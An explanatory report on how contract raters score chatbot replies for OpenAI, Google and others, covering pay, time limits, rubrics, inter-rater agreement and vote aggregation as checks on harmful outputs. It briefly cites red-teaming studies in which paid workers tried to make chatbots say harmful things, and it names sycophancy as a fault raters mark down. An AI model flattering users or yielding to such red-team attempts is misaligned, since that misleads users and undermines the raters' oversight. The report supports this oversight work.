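# Contractor ratings of AI outputs as risk evaluation, and how to improve them

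## What contract raters do and how their ratings are used

Companies that develop large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay outside workers to read and score what the models write. These raters usually work through a staffing firm or an online platform. They may judge whether a reply is correct, whether its tone suits the question, or whether it could hurt somebody. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report by the technology news site 404 Media that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has thousands of such contractors and that some lost the job for using AI to do it. The practice is common in the industry. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic confirmed it uses human review, and that Google's chatbot Gemini carries a notice disclosing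 human review.

Developers want the scores mainly as a guide to quality. But raters also read the kind of text in which serious faults would appear, such as a wrong drug dose or a reply that encourages a user's suicidal thoughts. Their scores could make a chatbot more pleasant to use even if they miss those faults.

### One task, from prompt to score

Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI in a programme known internally as Project Lily. Cox (2026) described the work in detail for 404 Media in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, drawing on leaked instruction guides, Slack channels and the prompts themselves. A rater opens a dashboard and picks a task. The screen then shows what a real user typed, sometimes a whole conversation, without the username. A summary above the text may show the user's past requests to ChatGPT and where in the world the user may live. OpenAI first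 runs the text through a filter meant to remove personal details, but admits that the filter misses some.

The rater reads the prompt and writes down what the user seems to want, then criticises and scores several replies that ChatGPT generated to that prompt. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, a summary of the 404 Media report, gives the scale as one to seven.

Many of OpenAI's criteria concern manner. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that raters mark replies down for emojis, a patronising tone, "AI-speak" and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. ChatGPT must also not claim to have a human life, as in "as a chef, I like to...", though it may say "I found some information". The accounts differ a little on accuracy. Cox quotes a guide in which OpenAI counts accurate help among the marks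 of an excellent reply, while Tom's Hardware writes that raters do not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI wants accurate replies but does not expect raters to look things up, though this is an inference.

Under the guide that Cox saw, raters must escalate any task that has "potential safety concerns" or contains personal information. This process is separate from the safety reviews that OpenAI has announced, in which the company looks at chats from users who appear to be planning to hurt someone.

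In a hypothetical case, a parent asks ChatGPT how much fever medicine to give a four-year-old, and it produces three replies. The first is correct but curt, the second is correct but full of emojis, and the third is warm, clear and well organised but gives twice the safe dose. A rater with no medical training may well follow the procedure as written and still recommend the dangerous reply by giving it a six. The rater would also have no reason to escalate it, since nothing about the conversation looks alarming.

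Raters on other platforms do similar work. Nieman Lab describes a worker on Outlier, a platform owned by the data-labelling company Scale AI, who scores replies in real, anonymised chats against a rubric (a set of written scoring criteria). If a user asked for a cover letter, she checks that the letter draws on the experience mentioned in the job description, is grammatical, and has the right tone. The chats often turn to literature, mathematics or health, where such a rubric gives her less guidance.

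### What developers do with the scores

The best-known use is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects many judgements of the form "reply A is better than reply B" and fits a second model, the reward model, to predict them. In the usual formulation the reward model assigns each reply a number r, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

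so that equal numbers give 50% and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot until it produces replies to which the reward model gives high numbers. Scores from one to seven will do as raw material, since any two unequal scores for the same prompt amount to a comparison. Random slips by individual raters matter little in this use, because over thousands of comparisons they largely cancel out. Shared errors do not cancel. If most raters prefer the warm reply with the wrong dose, the reward model will put a high number on it, and training will push the chatbot towards more replies like it.

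Contract workers also sort text into categories of harm to train safety filters. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (TIME, 2023) describes an early case. OpenAI set out to build a detector from labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. The detector would block toxic text in ChatGPT's output before it reached the user, and it could also help remove such text from the training data. Each harmful passage that a worker marks as harmless trains the filter to let similar passages through.

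Developers also use raters to measure models. Before a release, raters can compare replies from the new model and the old one, and the developer counts how often they prefer the new one. Raters also help check AI judges, which are language models that score outputs in place of people and can grade far more replies than any workforce could read. People grade a few hundred of the same replies, and the developer checks how often they agree with the judge. High agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the people were right, since a judge and a rater could agree perfectly on the fever question while both missing the dose.

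Google told the Guardian that its raters' scores are "one of many aggregated data points" that help it measure how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models" (statement reprinted in Casilli, 2025, *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*). Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* includes a nearly identical earlier statement. OpenAI is no more specific, saying on its help page about consumer data that it sends portions of users' content to outside providers for "data annotation and safety purposes".

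Google's word "directly" is important because ratings can together shape a system even if a single rating doesn't change a single result. For example, according to a document from the US antitrust case against Google, quoted by the search-marketing blog Hobo Web, raters' scores are one of two main sources of training data for certain ranking models. This is thin evidence because it rests on a blog's reading of a court document, and it concerns Google Search, not Gemini.

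If ratings really are one input among many, another input may catch a fault that a rater misses. This can happen only if one of the other inputs tests for that fault. Google did not name any of the other inputs in either statement.

### Why a score is not yet a risk evaluation

A score of two out of seven describes one reply. Someone evaluating risk has a wider question to answer, namely how much harm the system is likely to do in use, and needs three further quantities for it. Likelihood is how often the system produces the harmful reply under real conditions. Severity is how bad the result is when somebody relies on that reply. Exposure is how many people use the system for such things, and which people, since a wrong dose matters more to a frightened parent than to a pharmacist who will spot it. Roughly:

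expected harm = number of uses × chance of a harmful reply per use × average harm from such a reply

According to Cox, ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. If each of them asked one question a week, and one reply in a million contained an error that could kill, about 900 such replies would go out every week. The one-in-a-million rate is made up, but the conclusion holds for most rates. With this many users, a fault that is very rare per reply can still occur often.

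Average ratings hide rare, severe faults. If 99,999 of 100,000 replies are rated six and a single lethal reply is rated one, the average is 5.99995. If the next version of the model uses fewer emojis and the average rises to 6.1, the developer sees progress, whether or not the model still gives the lethal reply.

These are reasons not to treat a high average rating as evidence that ChatGPT is safe, but they are not objections to using Project Lily to improve its replies, which is the purpose Cox reports.

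### Who does the rating, and for what pay

The common picture of raters as very poorly paid comes in large part from the TIME investigation. Beginning in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text snippets to Sama, an outsourcing firm in Kenya, including graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* (2023). Sama paid its labellers between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023). Sama disputed parts of the story. According to LADbible, it said that workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that it asked them to label 70 passages in a nine-hour shift, rather than the 150 to 250 workers had described.

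Generalist raters in the United States, who are hired without a qualification in the subject they rate, have earned several times as much, though still not a great deal. Contractors who reviewed answers from Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, were paid as little as $14 an hour, according to a 2023 Bloomberg report summarised in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Raters whom the contractor GlobalLogic supplied to Google later earned $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, from the Communications Workers of America, surveyed 160 US data workers and found a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. The sample is small and the union has an interest in finding low pay, but the hourly figure is close to the others.

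Hourly rates also leave out unpaid time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a British rater on Outlier who started at $15 an hour and spent about 36 hours on paid tasks and 12 on unpaid training, which lowers his rate to roughly $11. Others on the platform said they earned $4 to $7 an hour after counting meetings and preparation. These figures are the workers' own estimates.

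The other end of the market consists of specialists with professional training in the subject they judge. Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI systems, told CBS News that its jobs pay $105 an hour on average (*Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*). That average is Mercor's own figure and includes jobs other than rating, so it does not show what a typical rater earns. One listing offers up to $350 an hour for expertise in psychiatry, for work that includes judging model outputs against evidence-based standards. This part of the market is large and growing fast. Bianet reports that Mercor's annualised gross revenue reached roughly $2 billion by June 2026, up from $760 million four months before.

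Only some raters are now low-paid, and they do not divide neatly into low-paid generalists and well-paid specialists. CBS News found a generalist listing that pays $50 an hour, and International Business Times reports that a Project Lily rater said the project paid more than $50 an hour through Mercor. A high hourly rate does not guarantee a steady income. A communications expert who spoke to Bianet went from billing twenty hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks.

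How much each kind of task pays matters for safety. A Stanford doctoral student earned $100 an hour writing hard reasoning questions for OpenAI. He told Stanford HAI, for *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024), that he had come to see the work as stratified, with graphic material paying the least and abstract expert tasks the most. This is one person's impression, and the psychiatry listing is an exception, since judging mental health advice is both expert work and safety work.

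### Measuring a rater

To measure how well any of these people catch harm, a tester needs outputs with a known correct verdict, called the reference label. This label usually comes from judges who take more time or are better qualified, or from an objective test, such as running code to see whether it works. The table gives invented results for one rater and 100 outputs.

| | Harmful by the reference label | Acceptable by the reference label | Total |
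|---|---|---|---|
| Rater flags it | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Rater passes it | 4 | 81 | 85 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all outputs that are actually harmful, here 10 of 100, or 10%. The miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that the rater passes, here 4 of 10, or 40%. Some researchers call this the false positive rate because they count approval as the positive result. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the rater flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%.

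Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these figures. This rater agrees with the reference label on 87 of 100 outputs, but a rater who passed everything without reading it would agree on 90, with a miss rate of 100%.

The base rate also affects how many flags are correct. In the table, 6 of the 15 flags are correct. If the same rater reviews 100,000 outputs of which only 100 are harmful, she will flag 60 of those and 9,990 acceptable ones, so only about one flag in 170 will be correct. Although her skill has not changed, whoever reads her flags now has a much more tedious job and more reason to stop taking them seriously. All of these figures also depend on the reference label being right. If the judges who set it overlooked the wrong dose too, the rater's miss counts as a correct answer.

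### What an adequate check needs

In this kind of test, the tester makes sure the rater sees the harmful output. Nobody does that in ordinary rating work, so catching harmful outputs there depends on more than a low miss rate.

Raters can only judge harmful material that they see. OpenAI says that by default it does not use content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces, or from the API that other firms use to build on its models, to improve those models. It also excludes temporary chats. Raters whose job is to improve ChatGPT should therefore never see these conversations.

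After seeing the material, the rater has to recognise that it is harmful. In the fever medicine example, she needs to know the dose or have time to look it up. She then has to report the harm, which requires a separate channel because a low score is averaged with the scores for emojis and tone. She also needs to know what to report there and have no reason to fear doing so.

Finally, someone with the necessary authority has to read the report and retrain the model, block the reply or hold back a release. The rater has no control over this step. Each of the four steps depends on the one before, so their chances of success multiply. If each succeeds eight times in ten, the whole chain succeeds about 41% of the time.

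## Instructions, time limits and pay

To recognise a harmful reply, raters need enough time, some knowledge of the subject, and instructions that count the harm as a fault. They control little of this, because the developer writes the instructions, and the developer or its contractor assigns the tasks and sets the deadlines and pay.

### How much checking fits into a few minutes

In 2023, contractors who reviewed Bard's answers for Google had as little as three minutes per answer, according to *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and interviews with the workers. They reviewed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without expertise in them, and one example in their instructions concerned the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Google's guidelines told them to make sure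 that answers contained nothing inaccurate or misleading, but to rely on "your current knowledge or quick web search". The guidelines also said that they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness.

Such a deadline leaves little time for checking. Suppose a reply has 500 words and makes 20 factual claims, one of them dangerously wrong. A rater who reads 240 words a minute needs about two minutes to read it, plus a minute to look up each claim. The table gives the number of claims she can check within each limit and the chance that the wrong one is among them if she picks at random. The three-minute limit comes from Alba's report, and the longer ones are for comparison.

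| Time limit | Time left after reading | Claims she can check | Chance of checking the wrong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 55 seconds | 0 | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 2 min 55 s | 2 | 10% |
| 15 minutes | 12 min 55 s | 12 | 60% |
| 30 minutes | 27 min 55 s | 20 | 100% |

These figures leave no time for reading the user's question or choosing a score, and just reading two such replies to compare them would take over four minutes. But a reply of 100 words would leave more than two and a half minutes for checking, and raters look up whatever seems suspicious rather than picking claims at random. This helps a great deal, but only if the wrong claim looks suspicious to them.

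Ed Stackhouse, a rater employed by the contractor Appen, told Alba that an automated system flagged raters who took too long. Google disputed this and said that Appen was responsible for all performance reviews. Google also said that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. Three minutes may well be enough to judge tone, but if that was the task, a high score is not evidence that anyone checked the dose.

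### What experiments on time limits found

Developers can't find the right time limit just by looking at how long their raters take. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) analyzes 13 tasks in which online workers linked names in a text to the people or things they referred to. Workers who took longer were significantly more accurate in three of the tasks and significantly less accurate in two. Some slow workers are careful and others are stuck, so timing data alone can't show how giving everyone another minute would affect accuracy.

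To test how time limits affect accuracy, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, randomly assigned each of 30 online workers one of three limits. Each worker had to name the breed of dog in 250 photographs. Average accuracy was 88% when each photograph stayed on screen for a tenth of a second, 98% for one second and 96% for two and a half seconds. Lim and colleagues suspect that boredom explains the small drop at the longest limit. The shortest limit reduced accuracy most when the dog was small in the picture, to 69%, compared with 95% for workers who had a full second.

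A wrong number in a long reply is also a small detail. But photographs of dogs are very different from medical advice, and each group had only ten people. Research on reading is closer to the raters' work. Lim and colleagues cite a study by Walczyk and others in which students understood texts better under mild time pressure and worse under severe pressure.

A different experiment suggests that extra time helps some tasks more than others. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges had 60 seconds to answer a question about a passage, and some also had to read arguments about the answers. Several judges who had to read arguments complained that they had too little time, so the researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds for half of the next examples. Accuracy rose most among the judges who had only the passage. The researchers concluded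 that lack of time was probably not the main problem for those who read the arguments.

These findings suggest that a developer can shorten a time limit up to a point with little loss of accuracy, and that the point depends on the task, but they don't include a miss rate for harmful chatbot replies under a three-minute limit. Lim and colleagues recommend running trials to find that point before the real work starts. For safety ratings, this would mean giving raters replies with known reference labels under several limits and measuring the miss rate for each. The trial is cheap, but acting on the result may not be, because if medical replies need fifteen minutes instead of three, the same wage bill pays for a fifth as many ratings.

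### Rating only the parts one understands

Google's guidelines used to tell raters to skip tasks for which they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. In December 2024, Google reversed this for its raters at GlobalLogic, according to Engadget, which cited a TechCrunch report on internal guidance. The new guidelines told raters that they "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge", but should rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the knowledge for the rest. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected to the change, having thought the point of skipping was to give the task to someone better.

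A Google spokesperson answered that the change need not affect Gemini's accuracy, since raters were supposed to score only what they understood, such as formatting. This is reasonable if the score counts only as a score for formatting. In the fever medicine example, the rater could give the dangerous reply a six and add a note that she can't judge the dose. If a doctor then checks the reply because of her note, the new rule works at least as well as letting her skip it, but the note is useless if only the six goes into the average. Google did not tell Engadget what happens to the notes.

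Google also mentioned another accuracy test, FACTS Grounding. By its own description, it measures whether replies are accurate "with respect to given inputs", meaning faithful to the material supplied with the question, and the parent who asks about fever medicine supplies none.

The old rule had weaknesses too. It worked only when raters knew that they lacked the expertise, and many people feel able to judge a question about children's medicine. Skipping also didn't guarantee that the next rater would know more. A safer rule would score accuracy separately from style and include "I cannot judge this" as an answer. The developer could then count the replies that nobody had checked for accuracy. It would have to pay specialists to check them or accept that the ratings don't cover that part of the product.

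### Clear rules and wrong rules

Better instructions can improve ratings a great deal. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, asked 307 people to look at 100 photographs of building entrances and decide whether each was barrier-free for a person in a wheelchair. The instructions came in three versions:

- Detailed rules: no steps, no doorstep higher than two centimetres, and a handrail on every ramp.
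- Incomplete rules: much the same, but without the height limit or the handrail.
- A general standard: a wheelchair user must be able to get in without help.

People with the detailed rules were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the incomplete rules and 74.9% for the general standard. Leaving out a few details removed most of the benefit. The detailed rules slowed the work, but only from 2.56 to 2.95 seconds per photograph.

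Laux and colleagues measured accuracy against reference labels that one of them had set by applying the detailed rules. A rater who judged from experience that a wheelchair user could manage a certain ramp without a handrail would therefore have been marked wrong, even if they were right about the ramp. The gain of almost eleven points shows that clear rules make raters reach the same judgments as whoever wrote the rules. A developer wants this if the rules are good, but if they are bad, raters will approve harmful outputs more reliably than they would with vaguer instructions.

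Meta had a rule of this kind. In August 2025, Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that sets out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train Meta's chatbots. According to the Reuters story, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the document permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though it forbade describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. A contractor who followed these instructions carefully would have rated romantic messages to a child as acceptable.

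Ordinary quality control would not have exposed the mistake. Raters who followed the document would have agreed with one another. A test of their work would also have relied on the document for the correct answers, so flagging such a message would have counted as a false alarm.

Meta told Reuters that the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them. Its spokesman acknowledged that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta's lawyers, public policy staff, engineers and chief ethicist had approved the document. US Senator Markey's office wrote to Meta that it was "inexplicable" that the passage was ever included. Reuters did not report how many such messages raters approved, so the case shows what the instructions allowed but not how much harm came from following them.

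Other parts of the document were deliberate compromises. Meta banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics, and the document's example of an acceptable response was a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The document also allowed chatbots to make false claims about a living person if they added that the claims were untrue. Meta had not revised some of the other passages Reuters asked about. A rater might think such replies are harmful, but she could not mark them as violations under these instructions.

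A rubric made up only of detailed rules is also likely to miss some severe harms, even if its rules are well written. Laux and colleagues borrow a distinction from legal theory between rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and standards, such as a ban on excessive speed. Rules suit frequent, similar cases, because someone has to work out the answer only once, while standards suit rare and varied cases, which nobody can list in advance. Emojis and sycophancy are frequent and similar enough for rules, but severe harms are often rare and unlike one another.

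A developer could keep the detailed rules and add one general question: "Could this reply seriously hurt someone, even if it follows all the rules above?" The answers would be noisier than the other scores, and some raters would use the question to object to policies they merely disliked. Someone who could change the rubric would have to read the answers. But the question would have given a contractor at Meta a place to report the passage about children.

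### Does higher pay produce better ratings?

Paying raters more may not improve their work. In two experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, Mason and Watts (2009) found that higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. They attributed this to anchoring. People who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than those paid less.

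Ho, Suri and colleagues got a different result on the same platform in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015). They asked 1,000 workers to proofread articles of 500 to 700 words into which they had inserted 20 spelling errors. They offered everyone $0.50, or $6 an hour if the job took five minutes. Some workers then learned that they would receive another dollar whatever they did, and others that they would receive it only if they found 75% of the errors that other workers had found. Both groups found on average 1.3 more errors than workers offered no extra money.

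Tripling the pay improved performance by 1.3 errors out of 20, and both differences were only just statistically significant. The conditional bonus was better value because Ho and colleagues didn't have to pay it to everyone.

Ho and colleagues suggest an explanation for the conflict with earlier studies. Workers on Mechanical Turk go unpaid if the customer rejects their work, and they often don't know how good it has to be, so it makes sense to try harder when more money is at stake. In the earlier studies, the tasks were easy enough to do well for low pay, or the instructions had already made clear what was expected. To test this explanation, Ho and colleagues promised some workers their base pay for finding a single error. Among workers offered no bonus, those given the promise found 1.5 fewer errors than those without it.

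Whether bonuses improve the work also depends on the kind of task. Ho and colleagues tried four kinds and found that bonuses helped only where people who spent more time also did better. They call such tasks effort-responsive. Proofreading is one, because a second reading turns up errors that the first one missed. Checking a drug dose is effort-responsive only if the rater can look it up and has time to do so. An extra dollar won't help a rater find the error if she doesn't know the dose and has 55 seconds left.

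Laux and colleagues tested a bonus alongside their three sets of instructions. Half of the participants could earn £3 on top of £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. Those offered the bonus were right 80.1% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the others, and took 27% longer per photograph. Among the three instruction groups, the bonus made a significant difference only in the one given detailed rules. The rules raised accuracy more than five times as much as the bonus did, though the reference labels gave the rules a built-in advantage.

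How an employer pays workers can matter as much as how much it pays them. Horvitz, Schwamb and colleagues compared volunteers with workers paid under several schemes and found that financial incentives can be used to trade quality for speed. An employer who pays raters per task and then shortens the deadline is likely to get faster but worse ratings, even if that wasn't the intention.

Bonuses for good work raise another problem, because somebody has to know which answers are good. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen compared fourteen incentive schemes, some of which used other workers' answers to judge this. Workers in the control group gave 2.08 correct answers on average, according to an extract in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). The two best schemes raised that average by almost half an answer.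 One tied pay to how well workers predicted their peers' answers, and the other punished workers for disagreeing with them.

A gain of nearly a quarter is large, but these schemes are better at catching ordinary mistakes than rare dangers. If nine raters in ten fail to notice that a dose is wrong, the tenth loses money by pointing it out. A developer that wants to reward raters for catching harm should base the bonus on outputs whose faults it already knows, and perhaps pay extra for a correct warning that no other rater gave.

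The evidence therefore supports the claim about low pay only in part. Higher pay can make people look harder, which helps when looking harder is enough. All of these experiments used short online tasks, and none followed professional raters over months to see whether better pay led them to miss fewer harmful replies.

### Turnover, complaints and fairness

Pay and job security may affect safety even if they don't improve accuracy on a single task. One worker on Google's Gemini told The Christian Science Monitor that recruiters were desperate for labour because "they burn people out pretty fast". High turnover means more raters are new to the rubric. This may not matter much on easy tasks, since previous experience of data annotation made a difference of only about two percentage points in the wheelchair experiment. It probably matters more when the instructions are 200 pages long and change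 often.

Workers with insecure jobs also have good reason to keep quiet. According to Alba, the Bard raters could contact Google only through a comments box on each task. In May 2023 Stackhouse wrote to the US Congress, warning that the speed of the work could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". The following month Appen dismissed six of the contractors, citing business conditions. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles such disputes, that Appen was retaliating for their organising and for the letter. They got their jobs back by the end of the month. Google said the matter was between Appen and its workers.

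Raters at GlobalLogic later made similar complaints in an April 2025 letter demanding better pay parity and job security, The Nation (2025) reported. GlobalLogic declined to comment to the magazine. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that more than 200 of the firm's contract workers on Google's AI lost their jobs after seeking better pay and conditions. Workers allege that GlobalLogic suppressed discussions of pay and dismissed organisers, and two have complained to the labour board.

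These disputes were about pay and working conditions as well as the quality of the product. Nobody has measured how many safety warnings raters hold back out of fear, but the risk is easy to see. A bad rubric like Meta's gets past the usual checks, and the raters who apply it all day are best placed to notice it. Higher pay won't make them speak up if they expect to be fired for it. They need a way to reach the developer directly and protection from dismissal when they use it. The developer would have to pay people to read the reports, many of which would be about something else.

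The terms that are fairest to workers are not always the ones that make them most accurate. Workers whom Ho and colleagues promised payment had better terms than the rest but found fewer errors. Lim and colleagues recommend time limits partly for the workers' sake, because a fixed fee gives a predictable hourly wage only if the task takes a predictable amount of time. Their participants seemed happiest with the shortest limit but made the most mistakes under it. Developers should pay raters a decent wage even if it doesn't lower the miss rate, and they still have to measure what their raters miss.

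## Repeated ratings and checks on raters

A firm that runs a rating project can check its raters' work by having several people rate the same output, hiding outputs with known faults among the ordinary tasks, or paying a second person to review the first one's scores. These controls work well against careless or dishonest raters, but most of them help much less when all the raters lack the same piece of knowledge.

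### How often raters agree

Suppose two raters read the same 1,000 outputs and each flags 20 as harmful, but their flags overlap on only 10 outputs.

| | Rater B flags | Rater B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Rater A passes | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The raters agree on 980 outputs, or 98%. That sounds excellent, but two people who each flagged 20 outputs at random would agree almost as often, because nearly every output gets a pass from both. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

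κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of outputs on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. By chance, both would flag 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the outputs and both would pass 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, so p_e is 0.9608. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa describes these two raters more fairly than their 98% raw agreement does, since each confirmed only half of the other's flags.

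Kappa also depends on the base rate, which makes it hard to compare between samples. If two raters work independently, and each catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones, their kappa is 0.72 when half of the outputs are harmful but 0.23 when 2% are.

Neither figure shows whether the raters are right, since both raters may have missed the same wrong dose. Low agreement is more informative, because when two raters disagree on a question that has a correct answer, at least one of them is wrong.

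### Agreement about harm

Published agreement figures for harm ratings range from poor to good. For an early study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) had three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations in which paid workers had tried to make a chatbot "say something bad", and score how well the attempt had succeeded. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.32 on a five-point scale when the researchers included the worker's own score of the attempt. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the scores to yes or no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the worker's score.

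Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, found much higher agreement. They work at Appen, the contractor that employed some of the Bard raters. Their 17 trained raters scored 2,904 replies from four models on a five-point scale with a written definition of each level. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that can also be used when some ratings are missing, was about 0.80.

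Agreement was clearly lower for one of the four models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. Van Doren and Ford attribute this to the model's frequent refusals rather than to real disagreement about harm. This is plausible, because the raters found only about 11% of Claude's replies harmful, compared with 62% for the worst model, and a low base rate can lower such a measure by itself. A developer who took low agreement as a sign of poor rating might therefore distrust the ratings of its safest model.

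Agreement among raters is also weak evidence that they agree with experts. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a public collection of safety ratings in which 123 people in the United States judged the same 350 conversations. In these conversations, people had tried to provoke a chatbot. An expert in trust and safety also labeled each conversation, and five other experts checked the label. The crowd's majority verdict differed from the expert label in 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe, while the reverse happened in 4%.

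If the expert labels are right, the crowd's mistakes were mostly failures to flag unsafe conversations. Aroyo and colleagues do not report the majority's miss rate, but it must be at least 30%. Their description of the sampling suggests that half of the conversations were unsafe, in which case the miss rate would be about 60%.

The experts write Google's rating guidelines, and the questionnaire also covered political opinions and brand endorsements, which many people would not consider unsafe. The result therefore does not necessarily mean that the crowd overlooked serious danger in a third of the conversations. But it is a reason to doubt that adding more raters will fix misses. Most projects use three to five raters per conversation, according to Aroyo and colleagues, and here even more than a hundred did not eliminate the disagreement with the experts.

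### Combining votes

When several raters judge the same output, someone has to turn their answers into one verdict. Suppose three raters work independently, and each catches 60% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones. Under a majority rule, an output counts as harmful if at least two raters flag it. The chance of catching a harmful output is then

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648

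Under an any-flag rule, one flag is enough, so the chance of catching a harmful output is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. The table shows each rule's results for 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful.

| Rule | Harmful outputs caught | Acceptable outputs flagged | Harmful outputs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 60% | 5% | 60 | 4,995 |
| Majority of three | 65% | 0.7% | 65 | 724 |
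| Any flag from three | 94% | 14% | 94 | 14,248 |

The majority rule triples the wage bill and finds only five more harmful outputs. Its main benefit is a large cut in false alarms, which is useful if a developer wants clean training data. The any-flag rule suits severe harms better, as long as the developer can pay someone to review more than 14,000 false alarms.

A majority vote is worse than a single rater at catching harms that most raters miss. If each of three raters independently catches 30% of a certain kind of harm, the majority vote catches 22%.

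### When raters miss the same things

These calculations assume that raters make mistakes independently. But a project may recruit its raters from the same pool, train them on the same rubric and give them the same deadline, so they are likely to miss many of the same things.

Suppose a third of the harmful outputs contain errors that none of the three raters can recognise, such as wrong doses, and each rater catches 90% of the rest. Each rater still catches 60% overall, so testing them one at a time would show no difference from the earlier example. The majority rule still catches 65%, but the any-flag rule catches only 67%, down from 94%. Adding more raters with the same gap in their knowledge can't raise either rule above 67%.

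*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of n correlated voters is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Here γ is the correlation between any two raters' votes. In the example it is 0.75 for harmful outputs, so three raters are worth 1.2 independent ones and a thousand are worth 1.33. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found the same problem with AI judges, nine of which were worth about two independent votes.

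A developer gains more by adding a rater with different knowledge than by adding more raters with the same knowledge. If a nurse replaces one of the three raters and catches 90% of all the harmful outputs, including the wrong doses, the any-flag rule catches 97%. The majority rule still catches 65%, because the other two raters outvote the nurse whenever she flags a wrong dose.

### Weighting raters by their estimated errors

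One way around this is to give better raters more weight. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate patients' true answers from conflicting records, which according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) became a workhorse of crowdsourcing. It can estimate each rater's errors even if nobody knows the correct answers in advance:

1. Start with a provisional verdict on each output, for example the majority vote.
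2. Treat these verdicts as correct and count how often each rater catches harmful outputs and wrongly flags acceptable ones.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate how likely each output is to be harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the figures stop changing.

In step 3, each rater's answer changes the odds that the output is harmful. A flag multiplies the odds by the rater's catch rate divided by her false alarm rate. A pass multiplies them by her miss rate divided by the share of acceptable outputs she passes.

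Say that 2% of outputs are harmful, which gives starting odds of 0.0204. Rater A catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones. Raters B and C are less careful, catching 40% and wrongly flagging 10%. If A flags an output and the others pass it, the odds are

0.0204 × (0.9 / 0.02) × (0.6 / 0.9) × (0.6 / 0.9) ≈ 0.41

which is a probability of 29%. If B and C flag the output and A passes it, the same calculation gives only 3%. A majority vote would get these two cases the wrong way round. And although 29% is still less than even, a developer could decide that any output with more than a 10% chance of serious harm needs a closer look.

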